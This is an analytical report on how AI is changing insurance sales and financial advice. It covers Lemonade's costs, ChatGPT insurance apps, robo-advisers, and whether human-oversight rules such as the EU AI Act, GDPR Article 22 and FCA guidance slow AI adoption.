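Lemonade, an insurer that offers standard cover, sells 98% of its policies without human agents, through its chatbot and direct links to other companies' software. According to the company, agents sell most American home insurance. At the end of September 2026 Lemonade had 3.5 million customers and 1,321 employees, or about 2,700 customers for each employee. In Benzinga's *Lemonade Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Daniel Schreiber said that the company had slightly more employees four years earlier, when it had half as many customers.

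Lemonade has fewer staff per customer but is not yet profitable. Hemenway (2026) reports in *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3* that its quarterly loss grew from about $37.5 million to $43.7 million in a year, even though revenue rose by 73%. Operating expenses rose from $141.2 million to nearly $192 million because the company spent more on sales and marketing.

Those expenses equal about half of Lemonade's quarterly premiums, which average $388 million based on the annual total of $1.55 billion. A 15% commission on the same premiums would cost about $58 million. The comparison is unfair to Lemonade, because an insurer that uses brokers has other expenses too, and some of the marketing will bring in customers who stay for years. But a direct insurer must find its own customers, and it can spend on advertising what it saves on commission. Lemonade expects its first quarterly profit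 at the end of 2026, on a measure that excludes interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs.

Lemonade's gross loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to claims, was 65%. Investors use this ratio to judge whether an insurer accepts the right risks at the right prices, but it does not show whether customers bought the right cover. If a fire destroys $30,000 of belongings that a renter insured for $10,000, the insurer's accounts include the $10,000 claim but not the renter's uninsured $20,000 loss. Lemonade does list among its business risks that customers may bring legal claims against it because their policies gave them inadequate cover.

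Retention figures can also be misleading. Lemonade tracks annual dollar retention, which compares the premiums a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year ago. Suppose 100 customers pay $400 each, 20 leave, and the other 80 pay $440 after a price rise. The insurer has kept 88% of its premiums but only 80% of its customers, so a brokerage that counts clients would report 80% for the same customer behaviour.

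### Insurance inside AI assistants

In February 2026 OpenAI approved an app from Tuio, a Spanish digital insurer, that gives personalised home insurance quotes inside ChatGPT. Insurance Times describes it as the first such app from an insurance provider. Insurify, an American comparison platform, launched its own ChatGPT app around the same time. *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears* (Hughes, 2026) reports that on 9 February an index of large American insurance companies fell by 3.9% and the broker Willis Towers Watson lost 12%.

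The two apps did much less than a broker does. Neither let users buy a policy inside ChatGPT at launch, according to Divine's *Stock Shock*. Insurify's app covers car insurance for individuals, while the brokers whose shares fell most work mainly for companies. An analyst who spoke to S&P Global expected a "relatively limited" short-term effect on the big brokers, and Robinson (2026), in *The February 9 Fallacy*, argues that investors misjudged what brokers do. Even so, most of the shares were still below their earlier highs in late March, according to Leader's Edge's *Insurance Brokers Plunge on AI Fears* (2026).

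Aviva planned the first ChatGPT app from a major British insurer (Hughes, 2026, *Aviva to launch first UK ChatGPT insurance app*), and the comparison sites MoneySuperMarket and Go Compare launched their own. Deloitte's *Rethinking insurance distribution in personal lines for the AI-empowered consumer* cites a count of more than 100 insurance apps waiting for release and describes the live ones as offering comparison and early-stage quotes. By September, AI agents could also get quotes directly from insurers' websites, so customers no longer had to install an app (Hughes, 2026, *AI leap allows insurer websites to quote directly to LLMs*).

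Some insurers keep the purchase outside the AI chat. Covertime (2026), which sells temporary car insurance in Britain, lets ChatGPT show a price range but promises that "No insurance is bought inside the AI". Customers finish on its website, where they go through the same process as everyone else. Lemonade, by contrast, is opening its system to customers' personal AI agents. It expects these agents to serve their users as its own staff would, so conversations could eventually take place without a person on either side.

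These arrangements can separate the advice from the sale. A customer might ask ChatGPT how much cover she needs, then ask an insurer's app for a price. The app could price that amount correctly even if the amount is wrong for her. The insurer may never see ChatGPT's answer, and no adviser is responsible for it.

Nobody outside the industry seems to have measured how much insurance people buy through AI. Insurance Times cites data from the vendor WaniWani showing that AI brings in close to 20% of digital insurers' new business, with ChatGPT alone accounting for around 15%. WaniWani has an interest in a high figure. Digital insurers also attract people who already shop online, so the share at an insurer that relies on brokers is probably much lower.

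### Life insurance and income protection

Software can also price life insurance. An applicant answers questions about age, health and smoking, and a set of rules accepts the application, raises the price, excludes a condition or refers the case to an underwriter. Simple cases can be very quick. COVER's *Subcontext adds ChatGPT capability for protection* describes a system that lets British insurers handle the first part of this process inside ChatGPT or Claude. Customers can get a price, check whether they are eligible, have an exclusion explained and book a callback. The customer therefore moves from software to a person at roughly the point where our broker would start asking about the family's plans.

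Income protection, which pays a monthly sum to people too ill to work, depends even more on those plans. Payments start after a waiting period, which people often match to the length of their employer's sick pay. Suppose the mother earns £3,000 a month and her employer would pay her in full for six months of illness. A six-month waiting period makes the policy cheaper and is sensible while she is employed. If she fell ill after leaving in the spring, she could lose £18,000 before the policy started to pay.

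A well-designed form could do better here than a tired broker, because software can ask every applicant whether they expect to change jobs. But companies have a commercial reason to keep forms short. Lemonade says its chatbot's "limited number of high-impact questions" dramatically reduces the time customers need to sign up.

A short application form can be better for families overall, because some give up on longer ones. Suppose that 10,000 families apply, and 1% of them are about to lose £160,000 of employer's cover. Asking about job changes would prevent an average loss of £4,800 for each of those 100 families, or £480,000 in total. But an ordinary family that gives up on the longer form and buys nothing loses a policy of £340,000, which is worth £10,200 by the same calculation. If more than 47 of the 10,000 families gave up because of the question, it would do more harm than good. An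 insurer could measure this by showing the question to a random half of its applicants. A broker can ask as many questions as he needs without the family closing the page, an advantage that speed figures don't measure.

### Commercial insurance

A small manufacturer with a factory, delivery vans and customers abroad needs several kinds of cover, and no standard policy fits it. Its broker describes the business to insurers, negotiates exclusions, compares their wording and helps with claims. The straight-through processing rate is a poor measure of this service because the firm pays for the parts that need a person. Better measures are how long the client waits for terms and how often a claim falls into a gap between policies.

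Insurers use AI mainly on their side of the exchange with brokers. BCG, a consulting firm, describes software that sorts brokers' requests, finds similar past cases and drafts a price for an underwriter to adjust. BCG estimates that this frees about 20% of underwriters' capacity and produces quotes up to 60% faster. Tanner Hackett, who runs the business liability underwriter Counterpart, told Morgan (2025) in *Agents vs. Algorithms?* that automated underwriting lets the company offer prices two to five times faster. BCG sells advice on such projects and Counterpart sells the insurance, so their figures are more like marketing claims than measurements.

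When an insurer quotes faster, the client's total wait falls by a smaller percentage than the insurer's own time. Suppose a broker takes five days to gather facts about a manufacturer, the insurer takes five to quote, and the broker takes two to compare the offers. If the insurer's part falls by 60%, the total drops from 12 days to 9, a reduction of 25%. The broker could save more time by preparing the facts faster, but would also have to check them, and a mistake about exports could leave the manufacturer without cover abroad.

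### Automated investment services

Automated investment services, often called robo-advisers, are older than insurance chatbots and raise the same question about what a person adds. A client answers questions about goals and attitude to risk, and an algorithm chooses funds and adjusts the portfolio over time. Some services, like the Vanguard one described earlier, also provide a human adviser.

Vanguard's better advisers kept about 100 more of every 10,000 clients a year than its weaker ones. If the service charges 0.3% of a client's savings, a client with Vanguard's average of $758,000 pays about $2,270 a year, and the 100 extra clients bring in about $227,000 in the first year. If clients had $20,000 each, the same 100 would bring in only $6,000. Better advisers can therefore pay for themselves with wealthy clients but hardly ever with small savers. Insurance commission works similarly,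 since a broker earns a worthwhile amount for insuring a factory but not for insuring a rented flat.

Fees can determine which service leaves the client better off. In the King's College London comparison, a fee of 1% a year cancelled nearly all of the human advisers' lead over the most cautious AI model. By the same method, a client with £100,000 in savings who paid 0.5% a year for a service combining software with an adviser would be about £20,000 ahead of that model after 20 years. This assumes that the cheaper service gave equally good advice, and some newer models were less cautious.

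Investors worry about this business as well. Deloitte's *AI's Wake-Up Call* reports that shares in several British wealth managers fell sharply after recent AI launches, including Hazel, a planning tool from the American firm Altruist. Deloitte describes two possible futures. In one, software replaces much of the advice and makes planning affordable for people who now go without. In the other, software does the preparation and clients pay more for a person's judgment. Both may happen at once, and the fees suggest that small savers would then use software while wealthy ones would keep an adviser.

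### Why agents use less AI than insurers buy

Morgan's interviews with insurance executives suggest that agents and brokers use AI unevenly, and that firms may use it less than their reported interest would imply. Michael Silverman, who runs an insurance agency in New York, uses AI for some service work but leaves conversations with clients to people, because he thinks buying insurance is emotional. Belen Tokarski of Mylo, which sells insurance online, said many customers ask to talk to an agent just before they press "purchase".

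These opinions come from a handful of executives, most of whom sell digital services. The surveys cited earlier, by the FCA and the brokerage Charles Schwab, were larger but covered financial advisers instead of insurance agents. They suggest that advisers use AI mostly for notes and emails, and that large firms are keener than small ones to use it in the advice itself.

Firm size explains part of the gap between agents and insurers. If a tool costs £20,000 to set up and saves five minutes on each policy, an insurer with a million policies saves over 83,000 hours. An agency with 2,000 policies saves about 167 hours, worth £10,000 at £60 an hour, so it loses money in the first year. Cheap general-purpose assistants change this calculation for emails and notes, but an agency must still connect a tool to its own client records before using it for advice.

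Insurers also direct their AI spending to their own operations. Deloitte finds that British insurers and wealth managers are focusing on back-office efficiency, and that some are stuck in pilot projects. Automating claims does not help an agent with a first client meeting. BCG blames insurers' own priorities. It estimates from its projects that two-thirds of the difficulty lies with people and one-third with technology, because companies buy software but spend too little on training staff and changing their jobs. BCG sells help with training and job redesign, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion is consistent with financial advisers' use of AI mainly for clerical work.

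Agents may also be cautious out of self-interest, because a tool that learns how they question clients could later let the insurer sell without them. Agents who suspect this would be reluctant to use an insurer's software even if it saved them an hour a day. An insurer could reassure them by promising in the contract not to use their conversations for its direct sales.

### Which differences hold up

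Most of the figures above come from companies that profit from favourable results, and none comes from a randomised comparison. Automated services and advisers also handle different cases. Lemonade's software completes only the claims it is authorised to settle, so its fastest payment, two seconds, is the time for the easiest claim and not the average one. If half of all claims took a minute and the other half took ten days, the average would be about five days. Customers also choose between the services, and someone who wants to discuss an illness or a factory will probably look for a person.

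The gain in speed on small claims holds up despite these objections. Even by Allianz's lower estimate of the old processing time, a claim that took four days now takes less than one, and the company compared the same kind of claim before and after. The exact percentage is doubtful, and a quiet storm season could account for some of the gain. The saving in staff also holds up fairly well, since Lemonade doubled its customers without hiring more people. But software can't explain all of that saving, because growth alone spreads some costs and the company now sells more car insurance than it used to.

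The evidence that automated services are cheaper overall is weak, because the insurer Lemonade still loses money and spends heavily to find customers. The evidence that either advisers or automated services give better advice is weaker still. If a bot settles half of all claims, that shows those claims were easy to settle, but not whether the customers had enough cover.

An insurer that sells the same policy through advisers and through a fully automated service could compare the two directly. It could offer a random half of its website's visitors a free call with an adviser, let the others buy as usual, and have independent advisers check a sample of policies from both halves against each family's needs. The comparison would have to include everyone who was offered a call, because those who accept are likely to have more complicated lives. It should also count the visitors who left without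 buying.

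## Do oversight requirements slow the adoption of AI?

Few rules for advice firms require a person to look at every case. Most hold the firm responsible for the result and let it decide how to check its software. Complying with such a rule takes far less time than having a person sign off on every case, so anyone who claims that oversight slows adoption has to specify which rule they mean.

### What the law asks of an advice firm

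| Rule | What it covers | Must a person act on each case? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk systems, including life and health insurance pricing, from 2 December 2027 | No, but a trained person must be able to overrule and stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Yes, unless an exception applies, and then only if the customer asks |
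| EU insurance supervisor's opinion (2025) | Other AI in insurance | No |
| UK Consumer Duty and Senior Managers Regime | Financial firms with retail customers | No |
| FCA pension transfer rules | Advice on giving up a guaranteed pension | Yes, a qualified specialist must give or check the advice |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | American brokerages | A supervisor reviews transactions, but the firm may select them by risk |
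| Model bulletin of the American state insurance regulators (2023) | Insurers | No |
| Rule 11 of the American federal courts | Lawyers' filings | Yes, a lawyer must sign |

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car or home insurance. The high-risk rules would therefore apply to the insurer's pricing of the couple's policy, but probably not to the broker's software, which only recommends how much cover to buy. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that a person can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the insurer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but nobody has to approve each price. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law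 postponed them to December 2027.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to serious decisions made solely by a machine. A firm may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law allows it or the customer explicitly consents, but the customer can then demand that a person review it. The conditions are stricter for health data, which life insurers need. An insurer's refusal to cover someone is a decision of this kind, but an adviser's recommendation usually is not, because the client can refuse it.

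European data protection authorities hold that Article 22 still applies when human involvement is only a token gesture. In a 2023 case about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In 2025 Britain loosened its version of Article 22 to let firms automate more decisions that don't use health or other sensitive data, but it kept the customer's right to human intervention.

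The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, published an opinion in August 2025 on AI that is not high-risk. In it, EIOPA explains how existing insurance law applies and asks for human oversight in proportion to the risk.

Britain has no general AI law for finance. The Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers Regime makes named executives personally accountable. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) concludes that both work well as long as people make the decisions. Mills expects them to come under strain once software acts and a person only approves or observes, because it becomes harder to show who took reasonable steps to prevent a mistake.

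In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which contains 20 short cases of good and poor practice. The cases create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA wants "meaningful human oversight" instead of box-ticking. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) describes a good example in which a firm keeps a live list of signs that a customer is vulnerable, which its chatbot uses to flag people who may need a human adviser. The firm chose this selective review without a rule prescribing it.

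American brokerages have a similar option. FINRA requires a qualified supervisor to review a firm's transactions, but a firm with a well-designed risk-based system does not have to examine each one in detail. A supervisor must generally approve advertising and other messages to more than 25 retail investors before use, while a personal letter to one family needs only to fall under the firm's supervision. In their bulletin, state regulators ask insurers for a written programme for governing AI and treat the extent of human involvement as one factor in deciding how strict the controls should be.

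Liability applies more widely than any of these review rules. An AI system has no legal personality in English law, as Mills notes, so a client has to claim against the firm. A new EU product liability law covers software from December 2026, but only for injury, damaged property and lost data. A family with too little life insurance would therefore have to rely on contract law or the law on advice.

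### How many firms use AI, and how much runs without a person

The latest official British survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), conducted with the FCA, found that 86% of 196 firms used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The mix of firms and the questions changed between the surveys, as The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out, so part of the rise may not be real.

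Measured adoption depends heavily on which firms respond. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI, compared with 16% of all firms. That survey counts a five-person brokerage the same as a bank. The FCA's 2025 survey of advice firms showed that adoption also varies with firm size among financial advisers.

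EIOPA reported in 2024 that 50% of European non-life insurers and 24% of life insurers used AI. American state regulators asked a broader question in separate surveys in the early 2020s, and found that about 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers used AI, planned to use it or were exploring it. Both sets of figures are old by the standards of this technology. Official figures for accountancy practices seem even scarcer. Choi and Xie studied 79 accounting firms that had all bought AI software, so their sample can't be used to estimate how many firms have not.

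Very few firms let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, work on their own. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey had deployed agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, had any with broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% of firms used or planned to use agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

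The 2% is a share of firms. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) counted individual uses of AI and found that 2% of them made fully autonomous decisions. Neither figure covers all the work done without human involvement. Mills points out that lenders had already automated the assessment of some loan applications, and adding AI to such a process does not remove a person from it.

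### When a review requirement would stop a firm

AI has spread slowly in advisory work, possibly because oversight requires reviewers, who take time and cost money. Oversight may instead help adoption by making cautious firms and clients willing to start using AI. Or the delay may come mostly from old systems, poor data, missing skills, the way advisers are paid and fear of liability, in which case changing the oversight rules would make little difference.

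The insurance broker example shows how all three could be right for different firms. Suppose software saves 90 minutes of drafting on each letter, worth £90, and review takes 30 minutes, worth £30. As before, 4% of the letters are wrong, and each wrong letter costs the client an average of £4,800. The broker's review catches 60% of these errors but spoils 5% of the correct letters, and each spoiled letter costs the client an average of £500. Clients then lose an average of £192 a letter without review and about £101 with it. The firm's gain depends on how much of that loss it has to pay.

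| Share of clients' losses that the firm pays | Firm's gain per letter without review | Firm's gain per letter with review |
|---|---|---|
| None | £90 | £60 |
| A quarter | £42 | £35 |
| Half | −£6 | £10 |

A firm that never pays for its mistakes would see compulsory review as a pure cost, but one that pays for half of them could not use the software profitably without review. The calculation leaves out the mistakes advisers make when they write letters themselves. Including those mistakes would make the software look better in the last two rows.

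If setting up the software, including connecting it to client records and training staff, costs £40,000, a firm that pays for no mistakes needs to write 444 letters without review, or 667 with it, to recover the cost within a year. A review requirement would then prevent adoption only at firms that write between 444 and 667 letters a year, because it would not change the decision of smaller or larger firms.

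### Evidence that oversight is a brake

If oversight requirements were the main thing slowing AI adoption, we would expect adoption to be lower where the law requires a person to review AI output. We would also expect firms to cite the requirement as an obstacle and to remove the reviewer wherever the law allows it.

No general rule requires British firms to have a person review each case, yet most of the agents in the Bank of England's survey recommend an action and leave the decision to staff. Firms must therefore have some other reason for keeping people involved. They may doubt the software, or they may fear the claims and penalties that follow a bad decision.

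In the Bank of England's survey, firms named existing British data protection law as their largest regulatory burden, followed by international rules such as the EU AI Act. Part of the data protection burden may come from oversight, since the law limits automated decisions, but it also governs which client records a firm may put into its software. The Bank's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, also held three meetings in late 2025 about what was holding back adoption. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), participants broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules. They were talking to their own supervisor, though, and may have held back criticism.

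Life insurers lag behind non-life insurers in adopting AI in both Europe and the United States, but only the EU lists life insurance pricing as high-risk. EIOPA also collected its figures before the high-risk duties applied. The lag must therefore have causes other than these rules. Life insurers sell fewer policies and handle fewer claims, so they have less to automate and less data to learn from.

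Allianz's claims systems provide similar evidence. In Germany, where Article 22 applies, software completes about half of the company's pet insurance claims without a person. In Australia, which has no equivalent right, a person decides every payment for spoiled food. German law makes automation easier than the text of Article 22 suggests, because it lets insurers automate decisions that grant the customer's claim. A rule that requires a person only for refusals can therefore preserve most of the speed of automation. Because the two systems handle different kinds of claims, the comparison shows only that a strict law does not prevent automation.

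The case that oversight requirements slow adoption is stronger where software takes actions. According to Mills, payment rules are written for a person to approve each payment, and they do not fit an agent that acts on a customer's behalf. He expects adoption to remain partial and dependent on repeated human intervention until rules on identity, authority and liability fit together. A better model would not remove the need for a person's approval, because that approval is built into the payment process.

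Regulated firms make a related complaint about general-purpose chatbots, which can tell a user what to do with her pension based on everything she has typed. Even if it uses the same technology, a British firm that offers more than general guidance must either give full regulated advice or use "targeted support", which addresses groups of people with similar characteristics. About 15% of the 5,026 British consumers whom Yonder Consulting surveyed for Mills in April 2026 already used AI for their personal finances, while about 9% of consumers receive traditional regulated advice.

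This may be the best evidence that regulation slows AI in advice, but the chatbots are also free or cheap, and users ask them smaller questions. The rules at issue cover whether advice is suitable and who is responsible for it. Even without human review, a regulated firm could not copy the chatbots, because it would still have to compensate clients for unsuitable advice. The firms making the complaint would also gain from lighter rules for themselves or heavier ones for the chatbots.

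In its *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, TheCityUK, which represents British financial and professional services, asks for clarity about how existing rules apply. This public position is milder than the claim that oversight slows adoption. Some of TheCityUK's members want worked examples, and others worry that examples will come to be treated as rules.

### Evidence that oversight helps firms and clients to start

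If oversight enables adoption, firms with good controls should adopt AI sooner and use it more widely, clearer rules should lead hesitant firms to adopt it, and clients should be more willing to use AI that a person controls.

Mills is the main advocate of this view. He argues that firms which can test, monitor and audit their systems will deploy AI more confidently, and that firms which can't will be slower or will expose customers to harm. This is plausible, and firms told him that clearer guidance on "reasonable steps" would make them more confident about autonomous AI. But he does not compare adoption rates between firms with strong and weak controls. The FCA commissioned his review, and he helped to build part of the framework it assesses, the Consumer Duty, while he worked there.

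The surveys cannot show whether oversight requirements slow adoption. In the Bank's survey, 94% of firms had firm-wide AI policies or standards, so there are few firms without them for comparison. Firms may also write a policy after they start using the software it governs. The FCA found firms that had deployed AI tools before deciding who was accountable for them, and these firms had nobody to turn to when problems appeared. They evidently did not need oversight to start using AI, though they may need it to continue.

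Testing with the regulator reassures firms more directly. The FCA says in *FS25/5* (2025) that it launched live testing to give firms "the confidence and certainty to invest". It planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each, too few to affect adoption across the industry. Applications to its AI Lab and testing environment have since risen by about 50% in a year, according to The Legal 500. That shows demand for help, but the applicants may be firms that would have adopted AI anyway.

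Clients are less willing to use AI as it gains autonomy. In the Yonder survey, 36% of consumers would use AI that assists them, 30% would use AI that acts with their permission, and 20% would use AI that acts alone within goals they set. Removing the customer's final approval therefore reduces the number of willing consumers by about a third. Because this approval is the customer's own, the survey does not show that a broker who had read the file would reassure customers who give up control, though the savings-bank experiment suggests that an adviser's name helps.

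Consumers most often wanted clear protection if something goes wrong (32%) and evidence that AI is accurate (30%) before they would use it, and 24% said nothing would persuade them. Adviser review is one way to provide that protection and evidence. A firm could also promise compensation or publish audited error rates, which would not require half an hour of review per letter.

Regulation may also reward firms for keeping a person in the process. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) suggests that a firm whose AI has little autonomy and much human involvement may be able to treat its use as relatively low-risk, so that parts of the FCA's guidance matter less. This makes it easier to start using AI, but it also gives firms a reason to add a reviewer just to get the low-risk classification, and that reviewer may have no time to read the AI's output.

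### Old systems, data, skills and pay

If the third explanation is right, adoption will vary with size, records and staff among firms that face the same rules. Small and large British advice firms are subject to the same Consumer Duty, but large firms are much keener to use AI. Ten firms account for 43% of the AI systems in the Bank's survey and 62% of those that firms considered most important. Compliance has fixed costs too, so this difference does not rule out regulation as a cause. But rules on reviewing each case cost roughly the same per letter at a firm of any size, so they can't explain a gap this wide.

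Firms also report these obstacles themselves. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises a global survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), in which poor or fragmented data, old computer systems and a shortage of skilled staff were still the persistent obstacles. In the survey, 81% of firms were adopting AI but only 40% had reached an advanced stage. The gap fits this explanation well, because a firm can try a chatbot in an afternoon but may need a year to connect it to twenty years of client files. However, managers may find it easier to blame old computers than their own decisions, and vendors who sell replacements have a commercial reason to agree.

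In the Bank's survey, the prominent constraints were information security, resilience against failures and limited transparency. Limited transparency is partly an oversight problem, because a broker can hardly supervise software whose maker won't explain when it fails. For systems built in-house, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding, but only 24% could do so for systems they bought. Better information from suppliers would therefore both speed up adoption and improve oversight. A firm that attributed slow adoption only to oversight requirements or old systems would have no reason to look for this solution.

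How advisers are paid should also affect how quickly they adopt AI, though nobody seems to have measured it. A law firm that bills by the hour loses income when software halves the hours, unless it raises its rates or finds more work. A broker on commission earns the same for a policy however long it takes, so working faster raises the broker's income only if more clients are waiting. If pay explained much of the delay, commission-paid brokers should adopt drafting software sooner than lawyers who bill by the hour, but the available surveys don't compare the two.

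Liability can slow or encourage adoption, as the calculation for the broker showed. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) says that a firm can't pass its responsibility to a vendor or a model. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, reports that lawyers expect the FCA to pursue AI failings at more than 200 financial companies. Law firms sell protection against this risk, however, and the FCA's chief executive told Parliament in the same month that he was not asking for new powers over AI. Even an exaggerated fear of penalties could delay adoption at a cautious firm, and removing a review requirement would increase that fear.

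### Fast adoption with nominal review

Adoption figures don't separate genuine review from nominal review, so a firm with nominal review will look better because it gets through letters faster. If its brokers spend 90 seconds on each letter, review costs £1.50 instead of £30. The firm keeps the full £28.50 saving if it never has to pay for its mistakes.

A rule that only requires a signature would do little to slow adoption or to protect anyone. The claim that oversight rules don't slow adoption may be true mainly of rules that firms satisfy only on paper. In the Bank's survey, human approval and checks before launch were common, but monitoring after launch was much less common. For the most important systems they bought, 81% of firms relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. These firms can prove that someone approved the output, but fewer could say how many errors that person catches.

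The postponed AI Act duties will allow a better test than any available now. From December 2027 they will apply to life insurance pricing in the EU, but not to car insurance pricing there or to either in Britain. Suppose that over the following two years the share of firms using AI for pricing rises by 5 points among EU life insurers and 12 among EU car insurers, and by 11 and 12 points among their British counterparts. Adoption would have grown 7 points less among life insurers than among car insurers in the EU, but only 1 point less in Britain, so the duties would appear to have reduced adoption by about 6 points. Insurers that sell in both markets might follow the EU rules everywhere, which would hide part of the effect.

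Regulators would have to start collecting comparable figures before the duties begin. They should also ask each insurer what share of errors its reviewers catch, because slowing adoption by 6 points could be worthwhile if reviewers find the errors but may not be if they sign without checking.
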